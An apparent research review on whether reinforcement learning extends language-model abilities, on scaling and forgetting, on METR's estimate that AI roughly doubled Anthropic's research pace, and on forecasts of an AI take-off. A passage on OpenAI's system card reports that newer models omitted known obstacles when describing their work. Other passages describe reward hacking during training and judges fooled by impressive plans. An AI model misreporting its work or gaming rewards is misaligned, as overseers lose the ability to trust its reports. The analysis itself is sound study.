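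Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change their result. In ProRL, another experiment from 2025, researchers trained a model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL as having uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. ProRL's model had only 1.5 billion weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about the models companies use for research.

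*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) shows how an overall score can hide gains on hard problems. It tracks problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts as the model is trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model learned to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems it could solve before. The gain therefore didn't show in pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Training only on the hardest problems, where none of eight attempts succeeded, raised pass@256 above the base model's on both sets of problems, while training on easier ones could lower it. The losses therefore seem to come largely from training the model on problems it can already solve.

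A developer still has to get a first correct answer to a problem the model always fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes one way to do this. The method samples many attempts to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, provides a teacher's help on a few of those problems until some attempts succeed, and then applies reinforcement learning. It raised pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a similar approach, which collects more worked solutions for problems the model can't solve and trains on those first. Both methods need help from outside the model, though the first needs only a little.

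In the largest of these experiments, *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Renmin University and the Chinese company Ant Group used reinforcement learning to train a model with a trillion weights. The share of mathematics problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) rose early in training and then levelled off, while the share it solved in one attempt kept rising. The paper calls the early phase "discovery" and the later one "sharpening". A researcher who looked only at the later phase would conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't help a model solve new problems.

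These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some new problems, especially early in training and when the training problems are hard. After that, it mostly makes the model more reliable, and it can narrow the range of problems the model solves. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that reinforcement learning sharpens a model where it already succeeds and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of its abilities.

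Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so in a strict sense reinforcement learning only makes answers the model could already give more probable. The survey cites a proof that no algorithm of this type can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer. But if a model would produce the answer only once in a billion attempts, its users can't get that answer in practice.

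This matters most for long tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts. If training raised its success rate to 90% per step, it would complete the task 35% of the time. The model could already do each step occasionally, but for practical purposes it can now do a task it couldn't do before. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) similarly observes that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of computation when answering, including many of METR's tasks.

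A research project is more like the ten-step task than like a competition problem, so pass@k on short problems probably understates what reinforcement learning can do for automated research. But if one step of a project requires an idea the model practically never has, making the other steps more reliable won't help.

The lack of a stronger teacher may not stop a model from improving either. Tang's team had the reinforcement-learned version of their model answer each question several times, and kept the shortest correct answer. They then fine-tuned the original base model on these answers. The fine-tuned model scored 92.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 89.1% for the model that wrote the answers. These are single-attempt scores, so the improvement may be more sharpening, meaning that the model more reliably gives answers it could already find. Still, the experiment shows that a model can usefully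 learn from its own answers once a program has removed the wrong ones.

### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Khatri's team ran the most careful study of how much a developer gains by spending more computation on reinforcement learning. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. For a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems, they found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

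R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting rate, C is the computation used so far, and A is the ceiling the model approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 2, close to the value for their best recipe, the model makes 90% of its total gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid, after which more computation adds almost nothing.

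The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-weight model, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. The ceiling for their best recipe was a success rate of about 61% on mathematics problems they had held back from training.

But Khatri and colleagues also found several ways to raise the ceiling. Calculating the model's final outputs with more precise numbers raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Larger batches of problems, longer answers and a larger model also raised it. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-weight one with a sixth of the computation. Many other popular adjustments, such as changing the order of the problems, mostly helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. So when a curve flattens, the developers have reached the limit of one combination of model, data and recipe. They may find a better combination,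 but they can't use the formula to learn whether one exists.

Small experiments can mislead, as they could have with the transformer. Some training recipes that did best in short runs did worse than others in long ones. An automated researcher that fitted the whole curve of performance against run length could spot many of these cases early, which would save a lot of computing power.

Better pre-training is one of the surest ways to raise the limit on what fine-tuning can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models after equal amounts of reinforcement learning and finds that those with lower pre-training error do better, and that this relationship gets tighter with more reinforcement learning. Tang's team found the same thing in a direct comparison. Their trillion-weight model reached 89% on the 2024 AIME after 3,600 steps, while a model with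 104 billion weights reached only 72% after 5,200. A company probably can't keep improving one base model indefinitely, and will have to pre-train a better one from time to time.

The computation needed for reinforcement learning may become a problem before any ceiling on its gains does. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1. When the model used 100 times as much computation to think before answering, its score on AIME problems rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, its score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a developer needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much thinking. Earlier estimates equated 1,000 times as much thinking with 100 times as much pre-training, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. Ord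 concludes that a step of that size would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning.

Companies could accept such poor returns because they initially spent so little on reinforcement learning. If it costs 1% as much as pre-training, ten times more of it raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once it costs as much as pre-training, ten times more multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that in July 2025 Grok 4 had reached the point where reinforcement learning cost as much as pre-training. In November 2025, Ord expected another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which gains from reinforcement learning would no longer be cheap.

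Ord's figure of a million is uncertain because he got it by multiplying two rough ratios. Epoch AI replies that there is little data and that better algorithms can make the curve much steeper. In the runs by Khatri's team, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as an older one for each tenfold increase in computation. A gain of that size would halve the number of tenfold increases required, reducing Ord's million to a thousand. But those runs were far smaller than o1's, so nobody outside the companies knows whether larger runs would gain as much.

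Ord also argues that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by letting them think for longer, which users have to pay for with every question. Epoch AI accepts much of this but points out that the price of any given ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. Between April and December 2025, the number of tokens needed to score about 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems fell from 43 million to 5 million, and the cost fell about threefold. Falling prices help a company that wants to run many copies of last year's AI researcher, but they help less if a take-off depends on the newest and most expensive model.

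*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post by an outside commentator, agreed with Ord on timing, predicting that progress on METR's time horizon would slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing costs. METR's estimate in November 2026 that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace is evidence against a general slowdown so far. The estimate doesn't refute Ord's narrower claim, because Anthropic was also buying computers and its own AI was helping with the research.

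### From checkable tasks to other work

To run research, an AI system must apply skills it learned on checkable tasks to decisions that no program can score. The results in the table above suggest that this may be difficult. In the first 150 steps, the model improved almost as much on new problems as on the ones it trained on. In the next 300 steps, it gained 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, even though both sets consisted of the same kind of mathematics. With just 2,000 training problems, it had probably begun to learn those particular problems instead of how to solve problems in general.

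More data helps. Khatri's team trained models on about 53,000 problems, and scores on AIME, an outside test, rose along with scores on problems held back from training. With small batches, though, improvement on outside tests stalled early while scores on the held-back problems kept rising. A developer who watched only the held-back problems would have thought the training was still working. Training on mathematics and code together produced steady progress in both.

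All of this is transfer between checkable tasks. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is hard to check. Even in mathematics and coding, reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of the acceleration, because models began reasoning for longer at about the same time.

Developers could reward work on tasks that are hard to check by having people or other models judge it. According to the survey of reward methods, the quality of the reward and of the base model matters more than the choice of algorithm. A bad reward can cause problems even in mathematics. In one trial by Tang's team, the rules didn't say that an answer had to stop, and the model learnt to add endless garbled text after it. The researchers noticed at once and changed the rules. If a model learnt to write research plans that impressed its judges but produced no useful results, researchers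 might need months to notice.

One small hopeful sign was that a language model used as a judge rated the trillion-weight model's solutions easier to follow than those of four leading rivals, although no part of the reward measured clarity. But the researchers had trimmed repetitive passages from the trillion-weight model's training examples, and the judge's ratings may not reflect what human readers find hard to follow.

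Companies might not need much transfer if they can turn research judgement into a task with a score. They could ask a model to predict which of two experiments will work, run both, and reward it for being right. Each question would then require two experiments, which take little compute with small models but a great deal with large ones. None of the experiments described here tests whether judgement learned from experiments on small models transfers to experiments on large ones, which may be the most important kind of transfer for a take-off.

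### Updating a model after release

Critics such as Patel and Sutton think researchers need a new insight before AI can learn on the job. Providers now update their models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). The main technical obstacle to more frequent updates is catastrophic forgetting, which the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) defines as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones.

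Developers have three common ways to limit it, and each has a cost:

- They can mix old training data in with the new, which is called replay. This takes extra computation, and anyone who fine-tunes another company's model usually doesn't have the old data.
- They can freeze the original weights and train a small number of added ones. The old abilities are safer, but the additions may be too small to hold everything the model should learn.
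- They can go back to the original model and train it again on everything collected so far. The last stage of *CoScale-RL* does this. Nothing builds up from one update to the next, so the developer has to store every lesson as data and pay for the training each time.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, studied where in a model forgetting happens. They froze different parts of small models in turn, trained the rest on new text, and measured what each model lost. Much of the damage was in the output embeddings of tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A token's output embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to score it as a possible next token. The damage probably occurs because each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the others, so the score of a token that never appears is only pushed down.

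A one-line change to the training algorithm reduced forgetting by 39% to 68% in the seven settings where training was stable, without making the model worse at learning the new material. Combined with replay, it reduced forgetting by about 80% in one setting, where a Qwen model learnt Korean. Repairing the same numbers after training recovered less than 5% of the loss, so the change has to operate during training.

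This improves an existing method with few extra resources, as the incremental view would predict. But the largest model tested had 12 billion weights, and the fix works where the new text leaves out much of the vocabulary. An AI company that updated a model on its own researchers' daily work might see other kinds of forgetting. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system for updating a model from feedback on its work while rehearsing past experience, cites a finding that larger language models forget more. If so, results from small models understate how hard the problem is.

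The decline in pass@256 during reinforcement learning looks like a related problem. The model lost the ability to solve some mathematics problems while it trained on others, so forgetting isn't limited to updates with unfamiliar material.

To do AI research, a model might need only regular retraining on the records of past projects, not continuous updates. The experiments on forgetting measure how much old knowledge a model keeps after such training. They provide much less evidence about whether a model could learn what a researcher learns in a year on a difficult project, which is the ability the critics have in mind.

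### A result that would favour each side

A company with a frontier model could test the central disagreement. It would set aside for testing research problems that its base model failed to solve in, say, 10,000 attempts each, then train the model by reinforcement learning on other checkable tasks, without help from a stronger model or human solutions. It would also ask experienced researchers to compare what the trained model chose to try next with what their colleagues chose, without knowing which choices were the model's.

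The strongest evidence for the incremental view would be a trained model that solved a good share of the held-out problems and made choices that researchers liked as much as their colleagues'. That would mean reinforcement learning had added abilities that carry over to the hardest part of AI research. The view that a new insight is needed would be best supported if the model kept improving at its training tasks but still made poor choices and failed on the held-out problems, even with larger base models and longer training.

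## How far AI already speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far of how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR found that the pace of the company's research had roughly doubled and that AI was the main cause, but both findings are very uncertain, and much of the evidence behind them is secret.

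### What METR saw

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work, and that they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

According to METR's assessment, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, the material it received included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, internal surveys, spending on AI agents, and records of how efficient pre-training and reinforcement learning had become. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to the company's internal systems and unreleased models. METR therefore mostly interpreted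 Anthropic's measurements rather than making its own.

METR wrote about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the missing details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the very risks that worry METR. Both reasons are plausible. Anthropic was also planning to sell shares to the public later that month, so a good deal of money depended on keeping its secrets.

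METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's own findings depended on it. METR adds that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Publishing everything might therefore have improved the argument but not settled it.

### The change of pace

METR measured progress by the rise in Anthropic's scores on the AECI. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

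That interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the data. Other reasonable analyses by METR gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, a year would bring only about 13 months of progress at the old pace. METR's overall judgement is that the figure is roughly 2, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Adding these models can change the scores of Anthropic's own, because the index rates all the models and tests together. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considers for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does, which would distort the comparison.

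Anthropic may also have been catching up. It used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index, but by November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were almost level, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He thinks there is at least some chance that Anthropic's trend changed because its resources grew, its focus shifted and it was catching up. A take-off requires the best AI to improve faster, and a company can catch up quickly without that happening.

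METR warns that growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. If Anthropic's normal pace was 30% higher than the one METR measured for that period, the acceleration would be a little under 1.5 instead of 1.9. Epoch AI found that the best models began to improve nearly twice as fast in 2024, so the industry as a whole was not having a slow period. If the baseline was slow, that was probably specific to Anthropic, which fits the idea that the company was catching up.

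The result also depends on models unavailable to the public. The Indian Express reports that three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure was 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and newer unreleased models raised it to METR's 1.9.

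Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out the idea that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, though he concedes that someone could argue this from the public models alone. This matters because a single jump would not be a sign of a feedback loop. But a handful of recent models can't establish a lasting trend. If the next few fell back to the old rate, a single jump would again look like the better description.

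### How much of the change comes from AI

METR examined Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, is not why scores began to rise faster. Anthropic was using more compute every year in both periods, so compute could explain the change only if its growth had also sped up.

The conclusion covers only the computation used to train models, so more computers for experiments, better data or a larger staff could still have contributed to the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but stresses that the guess is very uncertain.

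If both of METR's figures are right, Anthropic's pace of progress rose by 90%, and AI was responsible for about 72 of those 90 percentage points. Without AI, Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. AI therefore sped up its progress by a factor of about 1.6. If the overall speedup was 1.4, the lower estimate, the same calculation gives a factor of only 1.3.

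AI's share of the speed-up was probably smaller at first. METR thinks other causes played a large role when progress sped up in late 2025, and Anthropic attributed the jump that came with Mythos to human work. On this account, people started the acceleration and AI became its main cause during 2026. That is possible, but it means the 80% depends on METR's judgment of how much AI was helping, not simply on a comparison of the periods before and after October 2025. METR based that judgment on interviews, surveys and internal records, most of which outsiders can't see.

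Matheus Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum before METR's report came out, raised a related doubt about earlier claims of an acceleration. He estimates that scores on Epoch's index began rising faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools gave researchers much help. He suggests this happened because companies were scaling up methods that are expensive to scale but had started small. Progress would then be fast for a while and slow down once those methods took up a large part of the budget, similar to what Ord expects for reinforcement learning.

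METR's finding about compute partly answers Popst. If Anthropic had caused the acceleration by putting more compute into training, its training compute should have started growing faster, and METR says faster compute growth doesn't explain the acceleration. But Anthropic could also have moved compute from one kind of training to another without raising the total. METR had separate figures for many kinds of training, so it could have looked for such a shift, but the public can't see them.

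According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. These low expectations make wishful thinking a less likely explanation for the estimate, but they don't make up for the missing data.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next twelve months. It saw no evidence of significant limits on improving algorithms, on compute for training or experiments, or on data. However, its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so it isn't confident that it found them all. Anthropic removed the analysis of the individual limits from the public version.

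### Faster staff and faster progress

Anthropic's employees describe a far bigger change than METR does. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, the figure for users of Claude Mythos 5 was half that.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered them without much thought. People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an experiment that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. AI has improved a lot since then and probably no longer slows programmers down, but their ability to judge its effect may not have improved as much.

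A few enthusiastic respondents can also raise an average a lot. In an earlier set of Anthropic self-reports from heavy users, the median speed-up was 2 times but the mean was more than 3 times, according to a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, who doubted even those figures.

Suppose, though, that the employees are right about the tasks they give to AI. If a researcher used to spend 60% of the week on those tasks and now does them 12 times as fast, the tasks now take 5% of a week. The other 40% takes as long as before. A week's work now takes 45% of a week, so the researcher is about 2.2 times as productive overall.

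Progress also depends on computing power. If research output is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power, then 2.2 times as much labour on the same computers produces about 1.5 times as much research, close to the factor of 1.6 that follows from METR's estimates. The inputs to this example are invented, so the match is not confirmation, but the example shows that employees could honestly report a twelvefold gain on some tasks while the company's progress less than doubled.

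The employees may instead have meant that AI made them 12 times as productive in their whole job. If so, and if AI sped up progress only 1.6-fold, doubling the amount of research labour would speed up progress by only about 14%. Automated researchers would mainly add labour, so this reading of the polls, despite the large productivity gain, would count against a strong feedback loop and a take-off, unless the benefits have yet to appear.

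Some of the effects on benchmark scores probably haven't appeared yet. The October polls covered work with Anthropic's newest model, while the models METR measured were built with help from weaker AI. If the newest model is twice as useful as Mythos 5, benchmark scores would reflect that only after Anthropic had used it to build another model.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modeled what this would imply for a researcher's total output. Under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than doubled it in every model he tried.

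In a simple model, a researcher's output is the square root of the product of code and everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. With eight times as much code and no change in the rest, output is about 2.8 times as high. If computing power matters as much as labour, the company then produces about 1.7 times as much research.

The model assumes that extra code can partly replace other work. A researcher might run ten variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. A comment on Kwa's post considers the opposite case, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, then even nearly instant coding could at most double the useful code, because the researcher would run out of time for the other work. An eightfold increase in code suggests either that researchers do substitute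 code for other work or that much of the new code is of little use.

Kwa rules out the second possibility by assuming that each line of new code matches a line from before 2025 in quality and wordiness. That is a big assumption when AI can write long programs at almost no cost. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

### What Anthropic had told the public

Before METR's assessment, outsiders had to rely mostly on Anthropic's own risk reports. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of an earlier report on automated research and found that its conclusion lacked adequate support. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR considered the survey weak evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and possibly leading, and accurate answers to such questions are known to be hard to get. In its argument,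 Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

METR published a second report on the subject on 5 November. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the version that Anthropic published in August. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR also found that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

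The understatement suggests that companies won't necessarily exaggerate their progress. Anthropic had a commercial reason to look fast, but it also had a practical reason to look slow, because its safety policy attaches duties to such thresholds. Cotra, who now works at METR, went further than the review. It seemed to her that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", based on her reading of her colleagues' work and the company's policy.

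McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In his statement of 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stood against its safety policy. Because Anthropic holds the redacted data, its analysis could answer some of the open questions about AI's share of the acceleration. It would be more convincing if METR or someone else could check it against the same data.

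### The work that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. The company reported in September 2026 that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It used its own models to make the ratings, so the index depends on how well Claude distinguishes leading a piece of work from helping with it.

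Claude's share of the work rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months, but that alone would speed up research only modestly. If Claude did its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% as long, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. To reach METR's figures, AI must also be helping people with much of the work that they still lead. That fits METR's finding that researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, although METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

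By the same reasoning, research could speed up at most twofold when Claude leads half of the work and at most tenfold when it leads 90%. Most of the gain would come from automating the last part of the work, which is presumably the hardest.

Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's figures, in which Claude leads the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could be close to full automation by the end of that year. A straight line through the two published shares gives a similar result, with about 68% in June 2027 and 93% in December. But companies presumably begin with the tasks that AI does best, which would leave work that is harder to hand over, so the share may well start to grow more slowly before it nears 100%.

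### OpenAI's "High" threshold

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) reports the company's safety tests of both. OpenAI concluded that Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol doesn't. No model OpenAI had previously released to outside users had met it.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while a "Critical" one could create new ways. For AI self-improvement, High meant an effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. Critical meant fully automated AI research, or improvements of a whole model generation in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, sustained for several months. High therefore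 roughly matches what METR found at Anthropic, where AI assists people, and Critical is close to what most people would call a take-off.

OpenAI's assessment draws on five tests, which Mowshowitz describes:

- **Internal Research Debugging.** The model reads the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find the cause.
- **KernelGen 1P.** It writes a small program that does a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than an existing program with the same output.
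- **NanoGPT.** It tries to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a given level of accuracy.
- **PostTrainBench Lite.** It improves an already trained language model at a given task through further training, with limited time and compute.
- **MLE-Bench Revised.** It trains a machine-learning model on data from a competition, and OpenAI scores the predictions on examples the model hasn't seen.

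Of these, PostTrainBench Lite is the closest to AI fine-tuning its own successor. The model has to decide what data to use and how to train on it, and make good use of a fixed budget. This is real post-training work that a computer can score, so companies can also use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. An AI system that got better at such tasks could improve the training of the next system.

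But the AI is given the task and the measure of success. A company that post-trains its best model has to improve hundreds of abilities at once without damaging the others, and several of those abilities have no reliable score. Catastrophic forgetting, in which training on one task damages other abilities, may not show up in a test that measures only that task. A high score would be good evidence that AI can carry out small fine-tunes, the first rung of the ladder of changes, but much weaker evidence that it can design the training of a frontier model.

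Mowshowitz calls GPT-6.2 Astra's result on NanoGPT a huge jump and an example of how quickly AI can go from little help to very helpful. In the earlier contest with the same kind of goal, agents stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars, so the newer result suggests that this limit may move as models improve. He also says that some scores fell and that OpenAI shows too little curiosity about why. He thinks the tests alone give an incomplete picture but are good enough when combined with the company's experience of using the model.

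OpenAI's version of the capabilities index looks less dramatic. It has few data points, and Mowshowitz can't tell whether the new models are on the old trend or above it. Astra scores only slightly higher than Sol, although only one of them reached the High threshold and other tests show large differences between them. Perhaps the index misses much of what makes a model useful for research. If so, METR's main estimate for Anthropic, which relies on the same kind of index, could be too high or too low.

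Falling costs may help research as much as higher scores do. OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra beats GPT-6 Astra, released about two and a half months earlier, by 9 percentage points on a test of scientific work at a computer terminal, for less than a third of the cost. With a cost reduction that large, a company could run three times as many AI researchers on the same computers. However, OpenAI chose which results to advertise, so the saving on its internal research could be smaller.

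The system card also reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI considers the possibility that a model could give researchers a misleading account of an experiment, and that both automatic checks and human review could miss the error. Staff who use such models for research then have to spend time checking the results or risk basing later work on wrong ones. A benchmark that scores only the final product doesn't measure the time spent checking or the effect of errors on later work.

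### Research without a fixed target

All five of OpenAI's tests give the model a goal and a way to score the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes a more demanding method, called shadow evaluation, in which AI agents work on the same questions as human scientists. The researchers took questions from unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents had no published answer to copy. The scientists who wrote the papers then judged what the agents produced.

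Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Sceptics of premise 2 would predict this pattern. AI could write the code and run the experiments, which is the part of research that computers can check, but it fell short at turning an open question into a worthwhile finding.

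Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail. The authors knew the questions better than anyone else, so they were well qualified to judge, but they may have preferred answers that resembled their own. Using reviewers who didn't know which paper came from an agent would have made the test fairer, especially if they had also judged the human papers.

The agents also used publicly released models, while Anthropic's staff were using stronger ones. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. An agent that can make thousands of attempts may find a good result even if its first attempt is usually poor. The shadow evaluations therefore probably understate what AI can do inside a leading company, though more attempts help only if someone can recognise the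 good result.

Yet METR reached a similar conclusion with much better access. As McCandlish summarises it, AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. People at Anthropic still chose the questions, so METR's estimate mainly measures how much AI can speed up research that people direct. Nobody has yet been able to measure how much faster research would go if AI chose the questions as well.

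## Forecasts of a take-off before 2035

Any date for a take-off is an extrapolation or a guess. Published forecasts differ by decades, partly because most are about some ability of AI, such as doing every office job, rather than a take-off.

### The range of forecasts

Many of the earliest dates come from people who changed their minds in November 2026. Five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project brought forward their forecasts for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and for TED-AI, which would outdo top experts at almost every kind of mental work. Paul Christiano, once the best-known advocate of a slow take-off, now thinks much faster progress is likely within a year or two. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated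 much of mathematics. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself. Mowshowitz (2026), in the summary *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives Christiano's figure for superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government, but in Patel's words.

The clearest forecasts of a take-off itself come from a conversation Patel hosted between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind. They discussed a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computers until roughly ten years of progress happen in six months. This is narrower than a general take-off because it excludes any acceleration that depends on new chips or more data centres.

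Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, gives his own forecasts in *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

Larger groups tend to give later dates. Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, publishes about 1,900 people's combined forecast of when the first general AI system will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey's definition of AGI requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The research group AI Impacts surveyed academics in 2023.

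| Forecaster | Date | Event | Forecast | Kind of event | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | Nov 2026 | Software-only singularity within three years | over 50% | Take-off | Yes |
| Erdil, to Patel | Nov 2026 | Software-only singularity within three years | 10–20% | Take-off | Not stated |
| Patel | Nov 2026 | Automated research leads to AI as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030, perhaps 2027 | Take-off | Not stated |
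| Christiano, in Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year | about 1 in 3 | Capability | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | SAR | likely in 2027 | Capability | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | TED-AI before 2028 | 35–65% | Capability | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | Nov 2026 | SAR in 2027 | somewhat under 50% | Capability | Yes |
| Amodei, in Mowshowitz | Feb 2026 | A "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years | 90% | Capability | Not stated |
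| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | undated | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | Capability | Not stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | median October 2032 | Capability | Not stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Capability | Not stated |
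| AI Impacts | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task, or in every occupation | median 2047 for tasks, 2116 for occupations | Capability | Not stated |

None of these forecasts is a probability that a take-off will begin by the end of 2034. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's come closest, but they cover only three years, ending in 2029. If the chance each year stayed the same until 2035, Erdil's 10% to 20% would grow to about 25% to 45%, and a 50% chance would grow to about 85%. The 85% is probably too high for someone with Kokotajlo's views, because he expects full automation of AI research soon. If that happened and no take-off had followed by 2029, it would suggest that the feedback loop was weak.

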